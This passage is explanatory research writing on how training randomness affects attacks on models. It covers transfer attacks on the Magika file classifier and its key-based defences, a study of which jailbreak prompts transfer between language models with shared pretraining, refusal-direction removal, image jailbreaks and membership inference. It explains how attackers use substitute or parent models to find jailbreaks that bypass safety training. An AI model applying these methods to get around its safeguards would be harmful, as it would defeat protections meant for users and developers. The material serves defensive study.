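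*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes attacks that sample new models at each step, as if the attacker had infinitely many substitutes.

### Other secrets the attacker could sample

The same averaging works for secrets other than r. When Nasr and colleagues gave the private model a different architecture from the public one, an attack computed on the public model alone had to change more bytes. But the attacker could train substitutes with one to four convolutional layers of various sizes, keep those that were at least 95% accurate, and attack them all together. Success again rose with the number of substitutes.

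The third defence changed which bytes the private model read. It still read 1,536 bytes in three slices, but the defender moved the slices by up to a few hundred bytes and kept the new positions secret. This made the single-substitute attack much less successful. Attackers who trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each with its own random positions, raised the success rate above 90%. An attacker who could also send test files to the target and see its outputs could narrow down the positions, and then needed fewer substitutes.

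If each of the three slices had 600 possible positions, there would be 216 million combinations, far too many to train a substitute model for each. But the attacker doesn't need to guess the exact positions. Two slices that start 100 bytes apart still share 412 of their 512 bytes, so models trained with different positions probably learn much the same thing.

Nasr and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which they trained the private model on attacks computed on the public one. This helped as long as the attacker changed no more bytes than the training had allowed for. When the attacker changed more, attacks soon succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% to 97% when training allowed for 10 changed bytes and to below 90% when it allowed for 15. At Gmail's scale, even a two-point drop means a very large number of misrouted files.

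The fifth defence, gradient unpairing, changes the public model instead of the private one. Attacks transfer when the gradients of two models point in similar directions, so the defender fine-tunes the model to be published with the loss

L = (loss on the correct labels) + λ × (similarity of its gradients to the private model's)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The published model stays accurate, but its gradients are a poor guide to the private model's. An attacker who used only the published model did worse. One who trained further variants with the same kind of loss did better with each addition, and needed far fewer changed bytes to reach 90%.

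### One round of AES

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the standard cipher for encrypting data, which normally takes at least ten rounds. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks. The round replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around within each block, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with the key.

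The number of rounds matters because the network still has to learn from the scrambled bytes. In standard AES, changing one input byte alters 4 of the 16 output bytes after one round and all 16 after two. With more rounds, two nearly identical files would give the network completely different inputs, and Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly as they added rounds. They also encrypted every block separately with the same key, so the opening bytes that mark a file as a PDF always come out the same way and the network can learn to recognise them. Accuracy fell when they chained the blocks so that each depended on the ones before it.

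In a test of the defence, the attacker had 512 substitute models, each trained with its own key and seed. Even with 50 bytes changed, the attack fooled the target only 20% of the time. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google added it to Gmail. Google still publishes Magika, but Gmail no longer uses the public parameters. According to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), the public version recognises more than 200 file types and is downloaded over a million times a month.

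The evidence for this protection comes more from this experiment than from the strength of AES, because a single AES round is easy to break for anyone who can see both its input and its output. Here the attacker sees only the final file type, which reveals much less, but no security proof covers that situation. The attacker in this test also had fewer substitutes than the attacker who beat the secret slice positions using up to 4,096.

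Someone who obtained the private parameters and the key could mount the white-box attack again. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can query the system directly also does better than one who relies on transfer. They found that changing enough bytes at random, without using a substitute model, fools the defended model too, so some of the 20% may be ordinary error.

A real attacker also isn't limited to changing 50 bytes. In most common binary formats, more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes can be changed freely, and nobody inspects attachments byte by byte. The attacker can also send more than one file. If each file had an independent 20% chance of getting past Magika, at least one of ten files would get through 89% of the time. The chances are surely not independent, since the same model classifies every file, but a low success rate per file still gives less protection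 than it seems to.

### What makes a secret a key

A secret seed and a secret AES key are both random numbers that the attacker doesn't know, but they differ in p*. When only the seed changes, some edits fool most of the resulting models, so p* is high. A longer seed wouldn't have helped, because the attacker never tried to guess it. A key is useful if it changes the learned function so much that no allowed edit works for more than a small share of keys. The attacker then gains nothing by training substitutes with other keys, however many they train.

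According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a legitimate secret should also be easy to replace, and an attacker should learn nothing about it by querying the system. Magika's key only partly meets the first condition. A network trained on bytes scrambled with one key can't read bytes scrambled with another, so changing the key requires another training run, just as changing the seed does.

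The idea is older than the Gmail study. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed a public algorithm with a secret key, so that the defender would know something the attacker didn't. *Sitatapatra* (2019) had the more modest aim of preventing an attack on one copy of an image network from working on the others, and built a different key into each copy. Anyone who could watch one copy's inputs and outputs could still attack that copy.

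In some designs the key is a seed. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, fit a small network to each picture, using a secret 64-bit seed to set the starting weights and pixel order. The classifier then takes that network's internal activations as input instead of the pixels. Unlike an ordinary training seed, this one affects the input for every picture the classifier classifies. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 93% accurate with the right seed. Across 100,000 wrong seeds, its accuracy averaged about 30% and reached at most 57%.

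Rusu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the classifier's parameters and lacked only the key. Attacks computed on ten substitutes with other keys left the classifier 76% accurate, but attacks computed on a single adversarially trained network with no key reduced its accuracy to 39%. Another attack, which trained a replacement for the secret transformation, reduced it to 35%.

The same method reduced the earlier defence from *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) to 0%, although that defence had held up against attackers who guessed keys or trained substitutes with their own keys. So *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) goes too far in claiming that attacks break key-based defences only if the key leaks or the attacks use queries.

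The main reason to be careful about the AES result is that the 512 substitutes all used the same defence with other keys, which was the weaker kind of substitute in Rusu's experiments. Nasr and colleagues say that attacks from unrelated models might still transfer. They claim only that publishing Magika no longer gives the attacker an advantage.

### Random label splits

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, tried to prove that hidden randomness protects a classifier. They made the labels secret by tossing a coin for each of the N classes to mark it plus or minus, then trained a network to tell the plus classes from the minus classes. They did this M times with new coin tosses, which gave each class a secret codeword of M signs, such as + − − + −.

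To classify an image, the ensemble compares the signs of the M outputs with each codeword. It returns the class with the closest codeword if the fraction of signs that disagree is below a threshold r, and otherwise abstains. (This r is unrelated to the training randomness.) An attack counts as successful only if the ensemble returns a wrong class.

Suppose the attacker wants an image of a cat classified as a dog. In about half of the networks, cats and dogs have the same sign, so the output should stay as it is. In the other half it has to flip. Assume that the perturbation fails to flip at least a share δ of those. Then the outputs match the dog codeword in at most 1 − δ/2 of the places on average, while the ensemble requires a match of about 1 − r. If r is smaller than δ/2, the probability that the attack succeeds is at most

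exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

With δ = 0.3, r = 0.05 and 100 networks, this is 14%. With 500 networks, it is about 1 in 22,000. For the ensemble to resist an attack, the secret only has to make that attack fail on some of the networks.

The proof assumes that, whatever the perturbation, δ shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/N as the number of classes, N, grows. Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, by attacking 40 of the plus-or-minus networks with perturbations computed on an ordinary classifier. For most pairs of classes, the attack failed on a fair share of the networks. But many images could be pushed towards "frog" on nearly every network, apparently because the networks learned to detect frogs whichever classes they were grouped with. Redrawing the secret didn't change what the networks had learned about frogs, so p* was high for them.

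The guarantee covers an attacker who sends one batch of queries chosen in advance, but not one who adapts each query to the previous answer. Shi and colleagues estimate that direct adaptive attacks need 10,000 queries or more. Even for a single batch, one step of the proof is weak. The claim that an answer almost never depends on any one network rests on a count that treats the M outputs as unrelated to the codewords. This fails for queries close to the threshold, where a single network can determine whether the ensemble abstains. The guarantee is therefore better supported for attackers who send no queries.

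Abstaining would suit a mail filter, which could send any file whose type was uncertain to every scanner. Running hundreds of networks on each file would be less practical because of the compute required. Google's *Magika* processes hundreds of billions of files a week, according to its project page.

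## Jailbreaks across repeated pretraining runs of the same data

Nasr and colleagues could train thousands of substitutes for Magika because the network is tiny. Pretraining a large language model costs so much that safety researchers usually test a single trained model. They tend to attribute the result to the model's data and safety training, which assumes that another run on the same data would give the same result. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 150 small models.

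Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. *Jailbroken* (2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to such a request by submitting a modified version of it. For example, the attacker might present the request as part of a story. A template is a modification that fits around many requests.

### Two nested training functions

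A chat model is trained in two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the network to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and trains on a much smaller set of example conversations, some of which show refusals. It often also trains the model to prefer the better of two answers.

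Each stage is a training function, and the output of pretraining is an input to post-training:

b = pretrain(H, X₁, r₁)

h = posttrain(b, X₂, r₂)

Here b is the base model, X₁ is the pretraining text, and X₂ is the set of post-training examples, including their answers. Pretraining needs no separate labels Y because the next token of the text is the label. In these experiments, r₁ is the initial weights and the order of the text, and r₂ is only the order of the post-training examples.

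Writing the stages separately distinguishes two meanings of "retraining the model". A researcher can redraw r₂ and keep b, which takes relatively little compute, or redraw r₁, which requires a whole new pretraining run.

### The 150 models

Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection of models built from 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of pretraining text and the choices behind it, such as how to filter out low-quality pages and remove duplicates. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three base models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, that differ only in their seed.

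Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, changing only the seed, to produce 150 models. They sent every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each, about 9.6 million in all. A separate language model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or not. A model's vulnerability on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals.

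Each model therefore has a profile of 3,212 vulnerabilities. The researchers compared profiles using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall level, so if one model breaks 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation is still 1.

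Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a vulnerability. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. This noise would keep even two identical models from correlating at 1, so Chang and colleagues divided it out:

corrected correlation = r_ab / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

In this formula, r_ab is the measured correlation between models a and b, and ρ_a and ρ_b are their reliabilities. A model's reliability is how well its profile would correlate with a second profile measured from 20 fresh responses. The researchers estimated it by correlating the profile from the model's odd-numbered responses with the profile from its even-numbered ones. Because each half contains only ten responses, they adjusted the result upwards with a standard formula. For example, a correlation of 0.896 becomes a reliability of 0.945.

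In an early batch of twelve models, pairs with the same base model had an average measured correlation of 0.930. Dividing by a reliability of about 0.945 gives a corrected correlation of 0.984. To check the method, the researchers post-trained the twelve models again with the same seeds but divided the work among the GPUs differently, which changes the order of the additions. The measured correlation between the old and new versions was 0.945, and the corrected correlation was 0.9999.

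### Which jailbreaks work

The correlation between two models depended mostly on whether they came from the same pretraining run.

| | Same base model, new post-training seed | Same data recipe, new pretraining seed | Different data recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that break one model at least 90% of the time and also do so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
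| Success on the second model of the first model's best tenth of prompts, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Leads of 10 to 20 points between two templates that reverse on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the seed. The correlations followed the same order in all 25 recipes. Data can still matter a lot when the filtering is extreme. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier scored highest, and its models correlated at just 0.647 with models from the other recipes.

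A correlation of 0.811 means that one model's vulnerabilities account for about two thirds of the variation in the other's (0.811² = 0.66). Much of this agreement exists because some templates are strong and some requests are easy to refuse, whichever model receives them. The researchers could remove both effects for 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 templates with 300 harmful requests. This left only the effect specific to each combination of template and request. On this measure, models with the same base model still correlated at 0.946, but models from different runs of one recipe correlated at only 0.421.

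Keeping r₁ secret therefore does little to stop an attacker. If an attacker pretrained a substitute on the same data, gave it the same post-training and picked the tenth of prompts that worked best on it, those prompts would break the target about 93% as often as they broke the substitute. As with Magika, more substitutes would help the attacker find attacks that work on nearly every draw. About 0.5% of the prompts, or roughly 16, broke each of 75 models, one from each pretraining run, at least 90% of the time.

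The ranking of attacks is less stable. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model from the same base in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data. Some of these changes are between templates with similar scores, since each score averages only 5 to 24 prompts and the best template differs in a third of pairs even when the base is the same. But when one template led another by more than 20 percentage points on one model, the order still reversed 8.9% of the time on another run of the recipe, compared with 0.05% on another model from the same base. A paper that ranks attacks on a single model may therefore get a different ranking if the model is pretrained again.

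The profiles are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then matched each of the other 75 models to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, or 1,000 responses per model, 98% of matches were correct. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run was much harder, with 24 of 50 correct. Someone who can query a model might therefore be able to tell which public base model it came from, as long as its post-training resembles that of the references.

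### How often a model breaks

The data seem to matter more for a model's average vulnerability, which the correlations don't measure. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in this average across the 150 models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run within a recipe, and 19% to the post-training seed.

These shares are uncertain, because the 95% interval for the data recipe is 12% to 70% and the result depends on the judge. With Qwen3Guard, another model that labels refusals, the data recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. The finding about which prompts work is much more robust, because under both judges models with the same base were clearly more alike than other pairs.

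### Pretraining again from the same seed

The comparison so far changes both the seed and the run. To separate them, Chang and colleagues repeated one of DataDecide's pretraining runs twice on their own GPUs, with the same data, code and seed. Each rerun took about four days on eight GPUs. The initial weights matched the original bit for bit, and so did the order of the data as the researchers had reconstructed it.

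In short test runs from this seed, rounding differences of a few parts in a million appeared at the first training step and grew to about 2% of the size of the weights by step 100. By the end of the full reruns, the weights of two models with the same seed were about 94% as far apart as those of two models with different seeds.

After post-training, models from different runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844. The comparable figures for this recipe were 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models with the same base. Sharing the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985.

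Even that small effect may be due to chance, because few runs were available. The 95% interval around 0.844 is 0.835 to 0.853, but it accounts only for variation in the choice of prompts. The three pairs of released models with different seeds ranged from 0.793 to 0.833, so another choice of runs could easily shift the comparison. On harmless prompts, the same-seed runs agreed less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

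Two partial reruns separated the effects of the seed's two components, the initial weights and the data order. One combined the initial weights of one released model with the data order of another, and the other did the reverse. Models that shared only one component correlated at 0.822, whichever component it was, and models that shared neither correlated at 0.823. With so few base models, the standard errors on these differences are around 0.04 to 0.05, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the 0.03 from sharing the whole seed. It does rule out, fairly comfortably, that either component explains most of the agreement between models with the same base.

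So the model is identified by its completed pretraining run, whose result is b, rather than by its seed. A developer who has kept the data, code and seed but lost the weights cannot recover a model that breaks on the same jailbreaks. Li and colleagues found traces of the initial weights in trained language models. The reruns are compatible with that, since the first rerun's weights still pointed slightly in the same direction as the original's, but this trace is too faint to determine which prompts the model will refuse.

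Rounding errors affect pretraining much more than post-training. Repeating post-training with the same seed gave a corrected correlation of 0.9999, even though the additions ran in a different order, while repeating pretraining gave 0.844. This may be because post-training starts from a pretrained network and changes its weights relatively little, so rounding errors grow less.

This also changes which information is useful to an attacker. An attacker who reruns pretraining with the target's H, X₁ and r₁ gets a substitute hardly better than one trained from a fresh seed. But an attacker who has b and the post-training recipe can make a close copy of the target without knowing r₁ or r₂.

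### Changing the safety data

All of these comparisons hold the post-training data X₂ fixed. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in X₂ (110,800 of about 866,000 conversations) with the same number from other public datasets. They did this for the three base models of one recipe, and later for two related recipes.

Among models trained on the new safety data, the pretraining run mattered as much as before. Models with the same base correlated at 0.966, and models from different runs at 0.788. Changing the safety data altered the profile more than a new pretraining run did. A model trained on the old safety data and one trained on the new correlated at only 0.558, even when both had the same base. The researchers had predicted a correlation above 0.811.

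Most of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390. The old safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, so removing them probably left the models without training on similar prompts. On the other prompts, which use human-written jailbreak templates, models with the same base still correlated at 0.821 across the two sets of safety data.

Sharing a base model still helped after the change, since models from different runs correlated at only 0.470. But a company that post-trains a public base model on private safety data makes its model less similar to attackers' models than the 0.984 figure suggests.

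### Attacks prepared on a related model

Such companies are common, because adapting a public model is much cheaper than pretraining one. An attacker can then download the parent model even without access to the company's version. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *One Leak Away*, using several public models and five fine-tuned versions of each. Their attacker couldn't query the fine-tuned model and didn't know its fine-tuning data. Jailbreaks transferred better to a fine-tuned model when they were found on its parent than when they were found on an unrelated model.

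This attacker has white-box access to the parent and black-box access to h. Unlike DataDecide's base models, the public parents in this study had already had safety training, so the fine-tuned versions may have inherited weaknesses from both pretraining and safety training.

Jailbreaks hidden in images are harder for the attacker. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked models that take both images and text, using a small network to connect an image network to a language model. They used gradients to adjust an image until the model answered harmful requests. They tested more than 40 models, and the attack always worked on the model it was computed on.

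A jailbreak picture computed against one model almost never worked on another, even when the two shared the same image network or language model. Computing one picture against eight models at once didn't improve transfer. By contrast, attacks on Magika transferred better when they were computed against more substitute models.

Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between very closely related models. In one test, four models started from identical weights, including the randomly initialised connector, and trained on overlapping data. An image computed on one of them raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. In another test, they computed an image on a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on the same model after three passes. The score was about 40%, not far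 above the 30% the model reached without an attack.

Averaging over substitutes did work when the substitutes were close enough to the target. With eight near-copies, each differing from the target in one or two details of training, the attack came close to its maximum success. However, it failed completely against a target trained in two stages instead of one, even with eight near-copies. An attacker who averages over substitutes needs them to resemble draws from the target's own training function, and for these pictures a modest change in the training procedure was enough to make them too different.

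These results are compatible with the much higher agreement that Chang and colleagues found. The pictures were tuned to particular networks, so their effect could depend on quirks that other networks lack. Chang and colleagues took their prompts from existing collections, and nobody had tuned those prompts to any of the 150 models.

### Why text transfers better than pictures

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two networks can respond similarly to inputs while representing them differently internally. A change to the input should affect both networks similarly, but a change made directly to one network's internal signals may not have the same effect when applied to the other.

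They show this with a simple model. Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of d internal numbers, φ(x), and outputs the weighted sum w · φ(x). A second network uses the internal numbers Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on x works equally well on both.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the internal numbers instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the effect on the second network is as likely to hurt the attack as to help it. When δ is the strongest attack on the first network, the average size of its effect on the second is about √(2/(πd)) times its effect on the first, or 1.2% for d = 4,096 internal numbers.

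Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the images worked almost as well on networks with other seeds as on the attacked networks, but perturbations of the internal signals mostly failed to transfer.

To apply this to vision-language models, Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input and a picture acts more like a change to the language model's internal signals, because the connector feeds it in that way. This stretches the definition a little, since a picture is also an input, but it gave them a testable prediction. They computed text jailbreaks on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. Success ranged from 0 to 100%, so at least some text attacks transferred fully. Image attacks also transferred when the models'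 internal representations were similar enough.

An experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that separate pretraining runs differ by something like a rotation. For each of twelve models, they computed the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from a model makes it refuse far less. Removing a direction computed on another model with the same base worked just as well on average. Removing one computed on a model from a different pretraining run on the same data had almost no effect at first, but after the researchers applied a rotation that lined up the two models' signals, it had about 90% of the effect of the model's own direction.

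Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured similarity across 20 public language models. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly, then checked how far two models agreed on these neighbours. Rotating one model's representations doesn't change this measure. They then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other well. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so transfer doesn't require similarity.

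Angell and colleagues also increased the similarity by training a substitute to imitate a target's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks found on the substitute then transferred better to the target. Query access can therefore make up for some of what an attacker doesn't know about b.

### The judge and the size of the models

The main measure in the study by Chang and colleagues depends on WildGuard, a judge that misses many refusals. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of responses, they agreed with only 53% of WildGuard's verdicts that a jailbreak had worked, though WildGuard caught 98% of the responses they considered successful. Correcting for WildGuard's errors lowers the average vulnerability from 53% to 28%.

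Errors by the judge could also inflate the correlation between models with the same base, because these models write similar responses and the judge may make the same mistake on both. To check, the two researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Their labels gave uncorrected correlations of 0.635 for models with the same base and 0.479 for models from different runs. The difference of 0.156 has a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than the difference measured with the judge's labels.

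It is harder to predict what would happen in larger models. The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, and all of them come from one family with one architecture and similar post-training. The study also included models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. From the smallest size to the largest, the gap between sharing a base and sharing only a recipe fell from 0.204 to 0.171 when measured by refusals, but rose from 0.064 to 0.165 when measured by whether the response was harmful. Because the direction of the trend depends on the measure, it is a poor basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

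### How many runs an evaluation needs

The number of runs depends on how precise the claim about the data recipe has to be. Suppose a researcher pretrains n base models on a recipe and post-trains each with m seeds. The standard error of the recipe's average vulnerability is then

√(σ_b²/n + σ_p²/(nm))

Chang and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs (σ_b) and 2.1 points between post-training seeds (σ_p). An estimate from a single model therefore has a standard error of 3.4 points, about as large as the typical difference between a recipe and the average recipe. Comparisons using one model per recipe put the recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against each recipe's average over all six of its models.

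Three base models with one post-training seed each reduce the error to 2 points, and twelve reduce it to 1 point. Extra post-training seeds take less compute than extra base models but reduce the error less. Four seeds on one base model leave an error of 2.9 points, while two base models with one seed each leave 2.4. With fewer than eight base models, no number of post-training seeds would bring the error down to 1 point.

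Comparing two recipes takes more runs because both averages are uncertain. With three base models per recipe, the error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so an observed difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Three runs are more informative about which prompts tend to work. The average profile of three models from separate runs should correlate at about 0.90 with the average profile of another three, even without correcting for noise, compared with 0.76 for single models.

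These numbers come from 1-billion-parameter models with fixed safety data, so three runs is a minimum for similar experiments, not a general standard. At larger sizes, even three runs may take too much compute. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. One run is enough for a company to test the model it plans to release, but if it pretrains again on the same data, it has to repeat the search for jailbreaks.

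## Whether reading a model's weights helps reveal its training records

In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a person's medical scan, and wants to know whether it was in the model's training data. If all the training scans came from cancer patients, learning that the scan was among them reveals that the person had cancer.

As with adversarial examples, having the weights can't make the best attack worse, but researchers disagree about whether it helps. Two theorems have opposite conclusions because their assumptions about the distribution of trained models differ.

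### Two distributions of trained models

Suppose the attacker knows everything about the training except the randomness r and whether the record z was in the data. Random draws of r produce one distribution of models if z was in the data and another if it was not. The attacker has to judge which distribution the trained model h came from.

For example, the one-weight model trained on both A and B ends with a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Without A, training takes a single step on B, which halves the starting weight, so the final weight is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The last column of the table assumes the attacker initially thought A was equally likely to be in the training data or not.

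| Final weight | Probability with A | Probability without A | Chance that A was in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1/4 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1/4 | 0 | 100% |

A weight of 0.5 tells the attacker nothing because it is equally common in both distributions. Any other weight settles the question.

### When the loss is all that matters

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, began with the same comparison. Let θ be the trained parameters and q the attacker's prior probability that z was in the data. If the attacker knows the other training records, Bayes' rule gives

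P(in | θ) / P(out | θ) = [p(θ | in) / p(θ | out)] × [q / (1 − q)]

This holds for any training procedure with some randomness in it. To go further, they needed a formula for p(θ), and they assumed

p(θ | training records) ∝ exp(−total loss of θ on those records / T)

The temperature T measures how random training is. If two settings of the parameters have total losses of 10 and 11, the first is 2.7 times as probable as the second at T = 1 but only 1.4 times at T = 3. In the limit as T approaches 0, training always yields the parameters with the lowest loss. T = 1 gives the Bayesian distribution that Gubri and colleagues used to prepare transfer attacks.

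Adding z to the data adds its loss, ℓ(θ), to the total. This multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−ℓ(θ)/T), after which the probabilities need rescaling so that they sum to 1:

p(θ | in) = p(θ | out) × exp(−ℓ(θ)/T) / E_out[exp(−ℓ/T)]

E_out is the average over models trained without z. Dividing both sides by p(θ | out) removes everything about θ except its loss on z:

p(θ | in) / p(θ | out) = exp((τ − ℓ(θ))/T), where τ = −T log E_out[exp(−ℓ/T)]

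The quantity τ is the record's typical loss under models not trained on it, computed as a kind of average that gives extra weight to low losses. If half of those models have a loss of 1 on the record z and half have a loss of 3, then τ at T = 1 is 1.57, compared with an ordinary mean of 2.

Putting the ratio back into Bayes' rule gives the optimal test:

P(in | θ) = σ((τ − ℓ(θ))/T + log(q/(1 − q))), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

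With a prior of 1/2, a typical loss of 2.0 and an observed loss of 0.5, the membership probability at T = 1 is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. At T = 3 it is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, so the same low loss is weaker evidence when training is more random. This comparison holds τ fixed, although in general τ also depends on T. If only one candidate in 100 was in the training data, the probability at T = 1 falls to about 0.04.

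Differential privacy, a formal guarantee for training procedures, works by capping the ratio p(θ | in)/p(θ | out) for every possible record.

An attacker who doesn't know the other training records has to average this probability over the possible sets of those records, giving more weight to sets that fit θ better. Under the assumed distribution, this fit also depends only on losses, so the attacker may need to query the model on other records but still doesn't need the model's weights.

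### Approximating the typical loss

Nobody can compute τ exactly for a real network, because it is an average over all the models that training might have produced. Sablayrolles and colleagues tried one threshold for all records, then a separate one for each record, estimated from 30 extra models. On a small network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 77.1% with the single threshold and 77.6% with the separate thresholds, compared with 50% for guessing.

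The single threshold was right 90.4% of the time on a ResNet-101 trained on half of ImageNet without augmentation, and 68.0% of the time when training used strong random cropping and flipping. This fits the prediction that randomness hides records. But augmentation also narrowed the gap between the network's accuracy on training images and on new ones, so the drop may not be due to randomness alone.

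Their third test did use the parameters. It checks whether θ differs from parameters trained without z in the direction that a gradient step on z would have moved them. They tried it on a linear classifier (logistic regression) that told trucks from boats. With 400 images, this test was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the single loss threshold. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%.

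This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the optimal test compares each record's loss with that record's typical loss instead of using a single threshold for all records. The gradient test may have partly made up for the missing comparison. It couldn't be run on neural networks, because reordering the units in a layer changes the list of weights but not the function, so subtracting one network's weights from another's means little.

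### Ordinary training gives another distribution

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, rejected the assumption that trained parameters follow a distribution proportional to exp(−loss/T). A training method can approach this distribution by adding random noise of a carefully chosen size at every step and shrinking the learning rate towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent keeps taking sizeable steps, stops after a finite number of them, and gets its noise from the choice of batches.

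Under the exp(−loss/T) assumption, a lower loss on A always makes it more likely that A was in the training data. This fails even in the one-weight model. At w = 0.25, the loss on A is 0.28 and A was certainly in the data, while at w = 0.5 the loss is only 0.125 and the probability that A was included is 50%.

Suri and colleagues instead used a distribution in which the weights settle near a minimum of the loss and then jitter around it because each batch is different. Their formula implies that, with a small learning rate and no penalty on large weights, the jitter is about equally wide in every direction. Under exp(−loss/T), it would be wider in directions where the loss rises more slowly.

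A hypothetical network with two weights, a and b, shows why this matters. Let the total loss on the other training records be 5a² + ½b², which is steep in a and shallow in b, and let the loss on record z be a + b plus a constant. Training without z settles around (0, 0), and training with z settles around (−0.1, −1). Suppose the jitter has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions and the prior probability that z was in the training data is 1/2.

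| Final weights (a, b) | Change in the loss on z from (0, 0) | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (−0.1, −1) | Chance that z was in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1.35 | 17% |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 88% |

Both models have the same loss on z, so an attacker who sees only that loss can't tell them apart, but one who sees the weights easily can. If training produced weights with probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), the membership probability of z would be the same for both models.

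### The gradient and the inverse Hessian

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. We call it C because H already stands for the architecture. Near a minimum, multiplying the gradient by C⁻¹ gives the vector from the minimum to the current weights.

Let g be the gradient of the loss on z and G the gradient of the loss on the other records, divided by the number of training records n. Let η be the learning rate and μ the momentum, which is the share of each step carried over into the next. Leaving out two small terms that come from the penalty on large weights, the score that Suri and colleagues derived is

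score = ℓ/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂)/η

I₁ = ‖C⁻¹g‖²/n

I₂ = 2(C⁻¹G) · (C⁻¹g)

I₁ measures how far adding z to the training data would shift the minimum. I₂ is negative when the actual weights lie on the side towards which z would have pulled them, and this raises the score. The sum I₁ + I₂ is proportional to the squared distance of the actual weights from the minimum with z, minus their squared distance from the minimum without z. This is the same comparison as in the two-weight example.

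I₂ also has a simpler interpretation. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training records sum to zero. If the gradients of the known records don't sum to zero, but adding the gradient of z makes them do so, then z was probably the missing record.

The loss enters this score with a plus sign, which by itself would make a high loss suggest membership. Suri and colleagues argue, without a rigorous proof, that I₁ + I₂ usually grows faster than the loss term, so the score still falls as the loss rises.

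The theorem depends on several assumptions:

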